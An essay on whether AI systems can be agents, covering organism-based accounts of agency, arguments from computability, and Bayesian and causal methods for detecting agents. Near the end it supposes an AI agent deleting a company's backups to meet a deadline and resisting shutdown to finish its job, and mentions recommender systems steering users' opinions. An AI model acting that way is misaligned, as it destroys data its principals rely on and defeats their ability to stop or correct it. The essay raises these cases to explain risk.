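A longer explanation may be more persuasive, at least to newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, consistent with Field's finding that a short reading did little to change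 experts' minds. The audience chose to attend and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell which part of the event persuaded people or whether the change lasted.

The second approach seems better for most audiences, because a listener can accept it and still believe in souls. It will fail with people such as Fortnow, who reject its first step because they think a computer has no wants. A speaker can try to avoid the word "goal" and talk about a system that optimises a badly specified objective, as Russell does. If the listener replies that only a living thing can pursue an objective, rewording won't help, and the speaker will have to argue about whether that is true.

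## Can only living things be agents?

The most careful arguments that only living things can act start from the fact that organisms make and repair themselves, while machines depend on people to do it. A person can think this difference matters without believing in souls or special forces, although some people who thought it mattered did believe in them.

### Kant's watch and Driesch's embryos

Immanuel Kant distinguished organisms from machines in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch can move another but cannot make it. Nor can a watch replace a missing part, mend itself or produce more watches. A tree can grow new branches and produce new trees, and its leaves feed the trunk and roots that keep the leaves alive. Kant concluded that we have to think of organisms as if they had purposes, but he did not claim to know that nature contains purposes.

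When each half of a sea urchin embryo grew into a whole one, Hans Driesch took this as evidence of a non-physical life force, which he called entelechy.

Biologists found a physical explanation. Almost every cell in an embryo carries a full set of genes, and which genes it uses depends on signals from its neighbours and on substances it received from the egg. A cell that has lost its neighbour no longer gets the signals that would have limited it to half a body, so it can make a whole one. When the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated the upper and lower halves of a sea urchin embryo, the upper half grew only into a hollow ball, because it lacked substances from the lower part of the egg. This result is hard for Driesch to explain, since a non-physical director guiding the embryo towards a whole animal should have got the upper half to develop further.

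Driesch was right that an embryo is not like a clock, which contains no instructions for making clocks. But other machines can contain instructions. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with showing that a system capable of open-ended construction needs both a description and separate machinery that interprets it. Cells have both, but von Neumann's idea is not limited to cells.

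Present-day defenders of the link between life and agency accept Kant's observation but not Driesch's entelechy. They think agency depends on how a thing is organised.

### What an agent has to do for itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, compared existing definitions of an agent, many of them from robotics and AI, and drew from them a common definition: a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They then derived three conditions such a system must meet, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

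Individuality means that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell keeps making the membrane that separates it from the water outside. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define itself. But the regress could also stop at a human observer, who defines herself and then draws a boundary around a robot.

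Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. This is harder to pin down than it sounds. The source can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, since a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way on the way down. The diver is different because she jumped, and by jumping she changed how gravity and the air would act on her. In symbols, let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other:

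- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form, so they are symmetric between the two. The equation for *p* breaks this symmetry because it describes the system changing some of the conditions, at least for a time. For the diver, *p* includes whether there is ground under her feet.

Normativity means that the system acts by its own norms. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because they have no aim and so can't succeed or fail. Likewise, a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A bacterium, however, can fail to get the food it needs, in which case its chemistry stops and it dies. That need makes sugar good for it, whatever an observer thinks. The need and the activity must also belong to the same system. They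 don't when a cat warms her kitten, because the kitten has the need and the cat does the warming.

Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account is probably the best known of its kind, write that life is enough for agency but not necessary for it. Habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain one another as chemical reactions do in a cell, and something that isn't alive might have such processes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to them the requirement that an agent have a metabolism, which is stricter than what they wrote in 2009.

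### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, do make that claim. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where useful cues are scarce and often misleading, and few problems are well defined. Algorithms work in a "small world", where somebody has already fixed the inputs, the permitted operations and the objective.
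2. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the features of its surroundings that matter. To a tiny paramecium, water is a syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices that water is sticky.
3. No algorithm can do this in full. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and the things that matter in different situations have no property in common. A program that searched for the relevant features would first need to know where to search, which is the same problem again.
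4. What matters to an organism depends on its goals, and an organism has goals of its own because it must keep making itself or die. Something that cannot perish or suffer damage has no reason to act.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that all organisms, including bacteria, are agents, and that algorithms and other machines are not. They don't think a bacterium is aware of anything. Their account doesn't depend on randomness or gaps in causation, and they insist that it breaks no law of physics. A person could therefore distinguish sharply between life and machines, for reasons like theirs, without believing that living things start causal chains that nothing earlier determined.

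Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, comes a little closer to that belief. He argues that self-maintaining systems give rise to a distinct form of causation, in which actions replace events and norms replace laws. But he traces this causation to the way matter organises itself, starting with the simplest precursors of cells, not to anything added from outside.

The third step in Jaeger and colleagues' argument is the weakest. On their own account, a bacterium inherits a few habits, produced by endless trial and error among its ancestors, that make it respond to some chemicals and ignore everything else. These habits spare it an endless search for what matters to it. Training could spare a program the same search by giving it habits of attention that nobody wrote down. If inherited habits count as deciding what is relevant, it is hard to see why trained ones shouldn't.

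Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the program's world is still small, because its data and its objective came from outside. Yet a driverless taxi has to cope with the same ambiguous street as a human driver. Its sensors turn the street into numbers, but our eyes also have to turn it into nerve signals. The researchers also appeal to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some truths unproved, and ask whether we should be surprised that the world resists formalisation if even mathematics does. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a bacterium does anything a computer couldn't.

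Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes claims that are easier to check. He lists seven ingredients of general intelligence and argues that algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He says they cannot use common sense or cope with ambiguity, and that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, agree that LLMs are not agents, but they report that LLMs can explain jokes and have passed tests of common sense that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. If Jaeger counts explaining a joke as mimicry, we can no longer use his argument to predict what machines will be unable to do.

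### Do computers do anything?

In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë denies that computers do anything, even compute. He thinks any intelligence associated with a computer, as with a pencil, belongs to the people who invented it and use it.

Noë's reason is that human activity always involves resistance. A pianist has to struggle with what playing the piano requires of her hands and posture, and the music comes out of that struggle. People in conversation question one another's words and ask what they meant, which changes the language. On his view, we can't separate an activity from the struggle over how to do it. Computers make moves in games that people invented, but they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

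In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), Siddharth Muthukrishnan tries to turn this into an argument. Its premises are that human thinking is "entangled", meaning that we can't separate what people do from their reflections on why they should do it and by what standards; that computers' processing isn't entangled; and that nothing can think or do anything unless its thinking is entangled. He objects that the last premise is far too strong, because it implies that people aren't doing anything much of the time. For example, someone who drives home on a familiar road while planning dinner is still driving.

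The premise would also exclude the bacterium, which doesn't reflect. Noë might reply with a remark he quotes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, that irritability is the germ of having a world. A bacterium may be irritable in some basic sense, but then a program that changes course when a test fails may be irritable too. A few of OpenAI's models also refused to take part in the Hugging Face hack, which at least looks like resistance, though Noë could attribute that to their training.

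### A bacterium, a thermostat and an AI agent

The three conditions are easier to understand when applied to examples: a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a thermostat that turns on the heating, and an AI agent that a company has asked to move its customer records to a new database. Suppose the AI agent works for three days, writing and testing code, keeping notes and trying something else when a test fails. Barandiaran and colleagues assess the bacterium, and Barandiaran and Almendros assess ChatGPT. The table extends their reasoning to the thermostat and the AI agent.

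| Condition | Bacterium | Thermostat | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks itself off from its surroundings | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | No: people built it and maintain it | No: people maintain the model and the computers |
| Is the source of its activity | Yes: it changes how it swims | Barely: it has one fixed response to temperature | Largely: it chooses most of its steps |
| Acts by norms of its own | Yes: it needs the sugar to survive | No: its owner chooses the temperature | No: the company chose the task |

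The bacterium passes the test for agency with very simple equipment. It swims with whip-like tails called flagella and moves towards the sugar by changing how often they reverse direction. It detects only whether there is more or less sugar than before, not that it is moving through space.

A thermostat also returns a room to a preferred temperature. López-Díaz and Gershenson group it with flames, hurricanes and cells, which can all show stable or recurrent behaviour but whose norms have different origins. The thermostat's norm, such as 20 degrees, comes from the person who wanted the room warm.

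It isn't even clear what the AI agent is. The model is a file of numbers that may be serving thousands of other users at the same time, and the computers would run just as well with other software. If the work stopped, the model and the notes would sit unchanged on a disk, whereas the parts of a cell break down without one another. The AI agent also loses nothing if the records disappear. Barandiaran and Almendros take ChatGPT's failure to detect mistakes unless prompted as a further sign that it has no norms of its own. But they describe how developers have built self-evaluation into newer "reasoning" models, so this sign has become less reliable.

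The AI agent does much better as a source of activity. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT fundamentally reactive, because a prompt starts it and it continues from there, but they accept that with extra memory, planning and tools, more of the activity originates in the model. By the third day, most of what the AI agent reads results from something it did earlier. Like the diver, it can also change the conditions it works under, for example by installing a program or opening a connection to another server.

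So the AI agent, like the thermostat, fails two conditions, even though it can make and revise plans, which the bacterium cannot. It would rank far above both on most of Chai and Railton's seven capacities. The organism-based conditions evidently depend more on whose goals a thing pursues than on how well it pursues them. Barandiaran and Almendros come close to accepting this. They concede that theories that explain the mind as information processing can readily count LLMs as agents. In their vocabulary, both humans and machines can have "goals", but only humans have "purposes".

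### Where goals come from

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some machines are agents because of how they learn. He counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not those trained by supervised learning. In supervised learning, a system produces an output, such as a label for a photograph, and training corrects the system by comparing its output with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system receives rewards that may depend on a whole series of outputs. For example, a chess program may learn to give up a bishop because this helps it win twenty moves later.

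Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is all that the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency require. Butlin requires more. According to *Machine learning, functions and goals*, reinforcement learning differs in being sensitive to what outputs are good for, and it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on what they encounter next. This description comes close to that of acting towards a goal, and it doesn't mention life.

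On Butlin's view, an LLM that had learned only to predict text would probably not be an agent. But developers now also train LLMs with reinforcement learning, including on problems that take many steps. If an LLM learns from this training which early steps lead to later success, the case for calling it an agent is much stronger.

Jaeger would reply that engineers chose the reward, so the goal is theirs. They did choose it, but natural selection gave the bacterium its response to sugar, which the bacterium didn't choose either. Jaeger's view is that sugar keeps the bacterium alive, while a reward does nothing comparable for a program. But organisms also pursue goals that don't keep them alive. For example, a Pacific salmon that swims upriver to spawn and die is plainly trying to get somewhere. Jaeger notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves, usually to benefit their offspring or relatives.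 That explains why such goals evolved, but an individual can still have goals that go against its own survival. It is therefore not obvious why a machine would need a life to preserve before it could have a goal.

### Is there a line between life and machines?

In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, the biologist Michael Levin doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between agents and non-agents. Every human being was once a single cell, and engineers can combine living tissue with machinery in many proportions. Anyone who thinks that only living things have goals should be able to say how much of a cyborg can be metal before it no longer has them. He sees no reason why only evolution should ever be able to produce systems with preferences and goals. He would rather place things on a scale according to how they can be influenced, from rewiring them at one end to reasoning with them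 at the other, and he thinks only experiments can show where a given thing belongs.

But the two ends of a gradual change can still be very different, as noon and midnight are. Michael Levin himself says it is too early to place any AI system on his scale, so his argument counts more against the claim that a machine could never have goals than against the claim that today's machines have none. He also thinks that "machine" and "learning agent" are names for ways of dealing with a thing, not for what it really is. Defenders of the organism-based accounts want to know what it really is, so they will feel that he hasn't addressed their question. Like the proponents of the dualist explanation, he tries to explain why his opponents disagree. He attributes their resistance to fear and insecurity, but even if he is right, that doesn't answer their arguments.

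Engineers might also blur the line between machines and living things by building machines that maintain themselves. *AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, in The New Atlantis, begins with the Aristotelian idea that a chair or a driverless car has only the function people gave it, while a living thing can thrive or fail to thrive. The writer then imagines a colony of robots on a decades-long mission to the asteroids. If the robots used local materials to found new colonies and evolved beyond anything their programmers expected, he thinks this would be a sign of artificial life.

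The organism-based theorists disagree about such machines. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that they could be agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson think it matters whether a purpose comes from within or from a designer, but that this difference alone can't separate every organism from every possible machine. They also warn that treating agency as something life simply has, without explaining how it arises, risks becoming a kind of vitalism. Jaeger is stricter. He argues that no purely algorithmic system could be an agent, even in a robot body, and expects general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biology laboratory.

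### Does the definition settle the question in advance?

A critic could also complain that the three conditions rule out today's machines by definition, and the history of the conditions gives this some support. One of the definitions that Barandiaran and colleagues started from, by Randall Beer, allows an agent to pursue "internal or external goals". Another, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, requires only that we can view the thing as sensing its environment and acting on it. The common core that Barandiaran and colleagues drew from these definitions doesn't restrict where the goals come from either. They added the requirement that the norms be the agent's own.

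They added it because, they argue, if a robot does well only by its designer's standards, we learn about the designer and not about the robot. This is a good reason to deny that a hammer has goals, but it is less convincing for a trained system that keeps working around obstacles when nobody is watching. Training has disposed the system to bring about a certain result, and this is a fact about the system, whoever is responsible for it.

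Defenders can also say that a definition of agency has to exclude things like flames and hurricanes. They are right, but other definitions can do this too. Chai and Railton's list, which includes planning and learning from surprises, would exclude hurricanes and still include the AI agent that moves the records.

The organism-based accounts are right that living things, unlike current AI systems, have to keep themselves alive by their own activity. This difference may well matter for other questions, such as whether anything can be good or bad for a machine. But the accounts don't show that only living things can act towards goals, unless "goal" is defined to cover only aims that serve a life.

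### Dangerous without being alive

Jaeger argues that because algorithms will always be tools, we should discuss the dangers of today's narrow AI and not the extremely unlikely emergence of true agency. This follows only if an AI system needs goals of its own to be dangerous. Russell's argument requires only a system that is good at pursuing a badly specified objective. Suppose the company tells its AI agent to finish moving the records by Friday and forgets to mention the backups. The AI agent might delete the backups to free up space, even though it fails two of the three conditions.

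If AI systems fail the conditions, that removes one possible source of danger. An AI agent with no life to protect has no reason, for its own sake, to mind being switched off. But if it has a job to finish by Friday, it might still try to prevent someone from switching it off on Thursday, because it can't finish the job if it isn't running.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't find their own conclusion reassuring. They criticise people who call LLMs mere statistical processors and then blame most of the risk on hype, because this ignores what the systems can do. Their analysis also suggests a risk in adding memory, planning and tools. These do little to give an AI system a life or norms of its own, but they make it more of a source of its own activity, which is the condition for agency that bears most directly on human control. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car has to decide how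 to avoid an accident with no time to consult anyone, and the more an AI system decides alone, the less people can oversee it. An AI system could work with hardly any supervision and still not qualify as an agent on the organism-based accounts.

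## Does being computable rule out agency?

Many people who deny that machines can act never mention life. Fortnow's reason was that a computer follows instructions, and he could say the same of a computer that repaired itself. We can turn this kind of reasoning into a short argument:

1. A computable system does only what its rules and inputs fix.
2. An agent starts something that rules and inputs had not fixed.
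3. So no computable system is an agent.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Descartes's tests and Lovelace's engine

The idea behind the argument is much older than computers. In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and behaved like human beings, and proposed two ways to tell them from real people, one of which was conversation. He could conceive of a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out in pain when touched in a certain place, but not one that arranged its words in enough different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

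Descartes's other test was range of action. He thought a machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps time better, but would fail at others because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He called reason "a universal instrument" that serves in all situations, in the translation on the web page *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*.

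Neither of Descartes's tests depends on whether the machine has started a new causal chain. He thought a machine could be recognized by its lack of varied behavior, and he concluded that animals have no minds for the same reason. His argument depends on a guess about engineering, that it was "morally impossible" (roughly, impossible in practice) for a machine to have enough different parts. He didn't foresee that one machine could do the work of many special-purpose ones by storing and running different programs. Chatbots now give sensible answers to most of what people say to them, so someone who still thinks they merely follow their programs needs a different argument.

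In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To warn readers against exaggerating its powers, she wrote that the engine could not "originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform. But she also pointed out that it could solve a problem nobody had yet worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to carry out. So she didn't think that the people giving the orders would already know the results.

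### What do the rules fix?

Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought she had good reason for her claim about the machine she knew, but that it didn't settle what other machines could do, or perhaps even what the Analytical Engine could do. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, the engine could too.

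Some people restate Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in predicting what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, a machine that only worked out consequences could tell us nothing new. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

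Fortnow warned that being hard to predict is not the same as having agency, so Turing's remarks on learning are more relevant. Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so Turing found it strange to say that it can do only what we know how to order it to do.

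Turing also addressed how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the rules that change are more limited and hold only for a time. The chess program that learns when to give up a bishop, for example, can use a fixed procedure to learn from its games, but nobody wrote the rule it ends up with.

The premise that a computable system does only what its rules and inputs fix can mean two things. One is that the program, the inputs and any random numbers together determine the output, which is true of every digital computer. The other is that somebody decided on the output beforehand, which is false of a machine that has learned. The first meaning doesn't make a machine a tool, because a machine is a tool only if people decide what it does. It also doesn't rule out goals, since the program and its training may have produced them.

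Turing suspected that people generalised about machines from the ones they had seen, which each served a narrow purpose. This is the habit explanation again, and he offered it when hardly anyone had seen a computer.

### Does an agent have to start something new?

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, defended something close to the other premise. He argued that if a man is responsible for shooting someone, he must have been able not to shoot, so nothing outside his power can have caused him to do it. He would not be responsible if someone else had forced his finger onto the trigger. Chisholm thought the same is true if the cause is inside the man. If beliefs and desires he couldn't help having made him fire, he could no more have avoided it than a badly built dam could avoid breaking in a flood.

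But the shot can't have happened without a cause either, because then nobody would be responsible for it. Chisholm concluded that the man himself must have caused some event, probably in his brain, and that no earlier event made him cause it. In his view, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved" when we act, a power some people attribute only to God.

This is agent causation, and it matches the strong reading of "starting a new causal chain". Chisholm also held that among inanimate natural objects, only events cause events. His distinction between agents and other things is therefore close to the one that the dualist explanation attributes to most people, although he was writing about responsible human beings, not living things in general.

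Chisholm raised a serious objection to his own view. If the man did nothing else to bring about the event in his brain, and nothing in him changed first, how does his causing it differ from the event simply happening? Chisholm could answer only that in one case the man caused the event and in the other he didn't. He added that causation between events is just as mysterious, since it is also hard to say how one event causing another differs from merely coming before it.

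This reply is not very convincing, because we can at least investigate ordinary causes. If we strengthen the dam and it survives the next flood, we have learned something about why it broke. But we can't vary the agent while keeping every event inside him the same, so it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether a person had this power or whether a computer lacked it.

Chisholm's argument also starts from moral responsibility. If it succeeds, it shows that a system whose every action has earlier causes can't deserve blame, which doesn't imply that the system can't act towards goals.

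Compatibilists think that even free will and responsibility are possible if earlier events determine everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments they have to answer. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, nobody could ever have done otherwise. The second is that nobody is the ultimate source of their actions, because conditions that guaranteed those actions existed before they were born.

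Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes thought freedom was doing what you want with nothing in your way. Others added that a person "could have done otherwise" if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to, which can be true even if earlier events determined what she wanted. The encyclopedia describes a case that refutes this analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she couldn't have wanted to, so she couldn't have picked it up. Many later compatibilists have argued that free will, or at least responsibility, doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

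Philosophers still disagree about whether Danielle chose freely, but she clearly acted. She wanted a puppy, compared two and picked one up. A being can therefore act towards a goal even when only one course of action is open to it.

The argument about ultimate sources doesn't rule out agency in this sense either. The encyclopedia contrasts picking up a cup of coffee, which a person does, with the beating of her heart, which happens to her. This difference remains even if the causes of both go back to before she was born. If agency is the capacity to act towards goals, earlier events can settle everything an agent does, so the argument against computable agents fails.

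### Brains are physical too

If the stronger definition of an agent excludes computers because they follow fixed laws, it should also exclude people, whose brains are made of cells that follow the laws of physics. We can call this the parity objection.

Turing considered the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, such as when a faulty traffic light shows red and green together. He agreed that there is no such set of rules. But he distinguished rules that we consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of nature that describe our bodies, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A person could have no complete set of rules to follow and still be subject to complete laws. Turing added that we could never say we had searched long enough to know that there were no such laws.

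Turing also compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. Whenever we explain an operation of the brain mechanically, we say that it wasn't the real mind and strip it away. We may eventually reach the real mind or find nothing inside the last skin. Turing admitted that this comparison wasn't a convincing argument, but it does explain why progress in neuroscience may not persuade a dualist, who can always locate the mind in whatever scientists haven't yet explained.

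Computers can use random events, and Turing recommended building a random element into learning machines. So if some physical events are random, and laws and inputs don't fix everything a brain does, the same can be true of a computer. Randomness would not help Chisholm either, since he thought nobody is responsible for something that happens by chance.

Another response is to accept that people aren't agents either. But someone who holds this view still has to expect people to make and pursue plans, so they can't dismiss the possibility that a computer will do the same on the grounds that it isn't an agent.

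John Searle responded that brains have something programs lack. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, summarise his best-known thought experiment, in which an English speaker produces correct Chinese sentences by following written instructions, without understanding Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, and that only a machine with "the same causal powers as brains" could think.

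Even if Searle was right, it doesn't follow that being computable rules out agency. Suppose scientists could calculate everything a woman's brain will do, as biologists could calculate the worm's movements. She would still have her brain, with whatever powers Searle thought it had, and would be as much an agent as before. So a critic who denies that computers can be agents has to identify something else they lack, such as a body or feelings, and show that agency requires it.

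### Could minds be uncomputable?

One way to escape the parity objection is to deny that a computer could do everything a human mind can. The philosopher John Lucas defended this position in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it from the late 1980s. Both argued from Gödel's theorem, which Jaeger and colleagues also invoke.

Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules *F* that can prove basic facts about arithmetic, a statement *G* that is true if and only if *F* can't prove it. Because *F* is consistent, it can't prove *G*, so *G* is true. Lucas argued that we can see that *G* is true, whereas a machine that reasons by the rules of *F* can't prove it. He concluded that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind, because the same argument applies to any machine. Penrose proposed that human understanding depends on physical processes in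 the brain that no computer could simulate, and he looked for them in quantum effects.

The standard reply is that we know only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and a machine that reasons by *F* can prove that too. To go further than the machine, we would have to know that *F* is consistent. We can be fairly confident of this for a simple set of rules. But a set that captured all of a person's mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and since people do contradict themselves, she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent.

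Turing answered a version of the argument in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limitations. He also thought we give too many wrong answers ourselves to take much pride in showing that a machine is wrong. We can outdo only one machine at a time this way, and a cleverer machine may be able to answer the question.

Lucas and Penrose convinced few logicians, and even if their argument worked, it would do little to show that computable systems can't be agents. Dogs and toddlers pursue goals without seeing that Gödel's statements are true. The processes Penrose had in mind would also still follow physical laws. A law could determine what happens next even if no computer could calculate it, so a person with an uncomputable brain might have no more power to start new causal chains than a computer.

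### Telling agents from devices

If a mechanism can be an agent, we need a way to tell which mechanisms are. Daniel Dennett proposes asking whether the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour better than the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics explains why a falling stone follows one curve and not another, but saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description ("start heating when the room is too cold") and the intentional one ("keep the room close to the chosen temperature") are about equally simple. The intentional stance is much more useful for a program that plays Go. A full mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary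 numbers, but we can say in a few words that the program wants to win.

Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. A *device* in their sense responds to inputs according to a rule, while an *agent* usually takes the best available step towards some goal. An observer works out how probable a system's actions would be on each kind of explanation, averaged over many possible rules or goals. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

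P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the average probability of the actions if the system is an agent, and *D* is the average probability if it is a device.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis was that the triangle responded only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, and the agent hypothesis was that it was heading for one of the four balloons. The table gives the odds calculated from the probabilities they report.

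| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Treating the wall-following triangle as a device with a rule for turning at walls predicts its path better than treating it as an agent that wants to avoid them. Neither explanation predicts the random moves well, but the method attributes them to a device by default because it has no third option.

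In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues found that a device explained this path better than an agent if they assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but that an agent explained it far better if they allowed for occasional changes. The path was the same in both cases, so whether the triangle counts as an agent depends partly on what the observer assumes. They accept this and call their definition of agency "relative".

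Timaite and Castelle go further, drawing on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency isn't a property of an individual system. They say people attribute it to one another and to things, so the same system can count as an agent for one person and not for another. They are right that observers matter, but who is watching doesn't affect whether the triangle will still reach the balloon if we put it somewhere else on the grid. Their view also doesn't support the argument from computability, because if agency depends on what people attribute, a computer can have it as soon as people treat it as an agent.

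### Nine moves out of ten

A similar but smaller example shows how such a calculation works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a thing on a grid can move up, down, left or right. Before it starts, we pick a spot far to its right and decide to count only moves to the right as moves towards the spot. The thing then makes ten moves, nine of them to the right.

Suppose also that a goal-seeker would move towards the spot 90% of the time, while a device that picks directions at random would do so 25% of the time. The evidence then favours the goal-seeker by

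(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.25⁹ × 0.75) ≈ 13,500

to 1. Each move towards the spot multiplies the odds by 3.6, and the one stray move divides them by 7.5.

We had to name the spot beforehand because every path leads towards something. If we had looked at the path first and then picked the one spot out of 1,000 that fitted it, we would have to divide the odds by 1,000, which leaves less than 14 to 1.

The result also depends on what we believed at the start. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the thing was a goal-seeker should still think, after ten moves, that it is probably a random device. Someone who is certain that no machine can have goals starts with a probability of zero, which no number of moves will change.

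Comparing the goal-seeker only with a random device is also too weak a test. The hypothesis that the device goes right 90% of the time, wherever the spot is, predicts the ten moves exactly as well as the hypothesis that it seeks the spot. Watching another thousand moves to the right wouldn't help us decide between the two.

But we can move the spot to the left and watch again. If nine of the next ten moves are to the left, the evidence favours the goal-seeker over the right-going device by almost 800 billion to 1, assuming the device's stray moves are equally likely to go in any other direction. If the thing keeps going right, either it was never heading for the spot or it hasn't detected that the spot moved.

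The thing might still be a more complicated device, with one rule for when the spot is on the right and another for when it is on the left. That device would behave just like the goal-seeker, so we can only compare the two descriptions by how simple they are. With two positions they are about equally simple, as with the thermostat. With a million positions and a maze of walls, the list of rules becomes very long, while the description of the goal stays the same length. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions better starting odds, doubling the odds for each bit saved.

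They point out that a program that works out the best move for any goal is itself a device, so the device description never has to be longer than the goal plus that program. They therefore suggest considering a description's computation time as well as its length. This also shows what is wrong with the argument from computability. Any goal-seeker that a computer can run is also a device that follows rules, so "it only follows its rules" and "it pursues a goal" can both be true of the same thing.

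### If its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. This test is much like moving the spot. By their definition, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They object that Orseau and colleagues' method might mistake the rock for an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

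Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

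and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that wants the cheese will therefore choose right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should switch to left once it has learned of the change. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it should also choose left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always sets off to the right would do neither.

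Researchers would apply the test more generally by changing how each part of a situation works and seeing which parts adapt. They can also separate goals from means. If they made the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues use the method to question an earlier safety analysis of recommender systems. Such a system might learn to push users towards extreme opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Other researchers had suggested rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from data on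 how past users behaved. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system could therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. Someone can accept this analysis and still believe that no program really wants anything.

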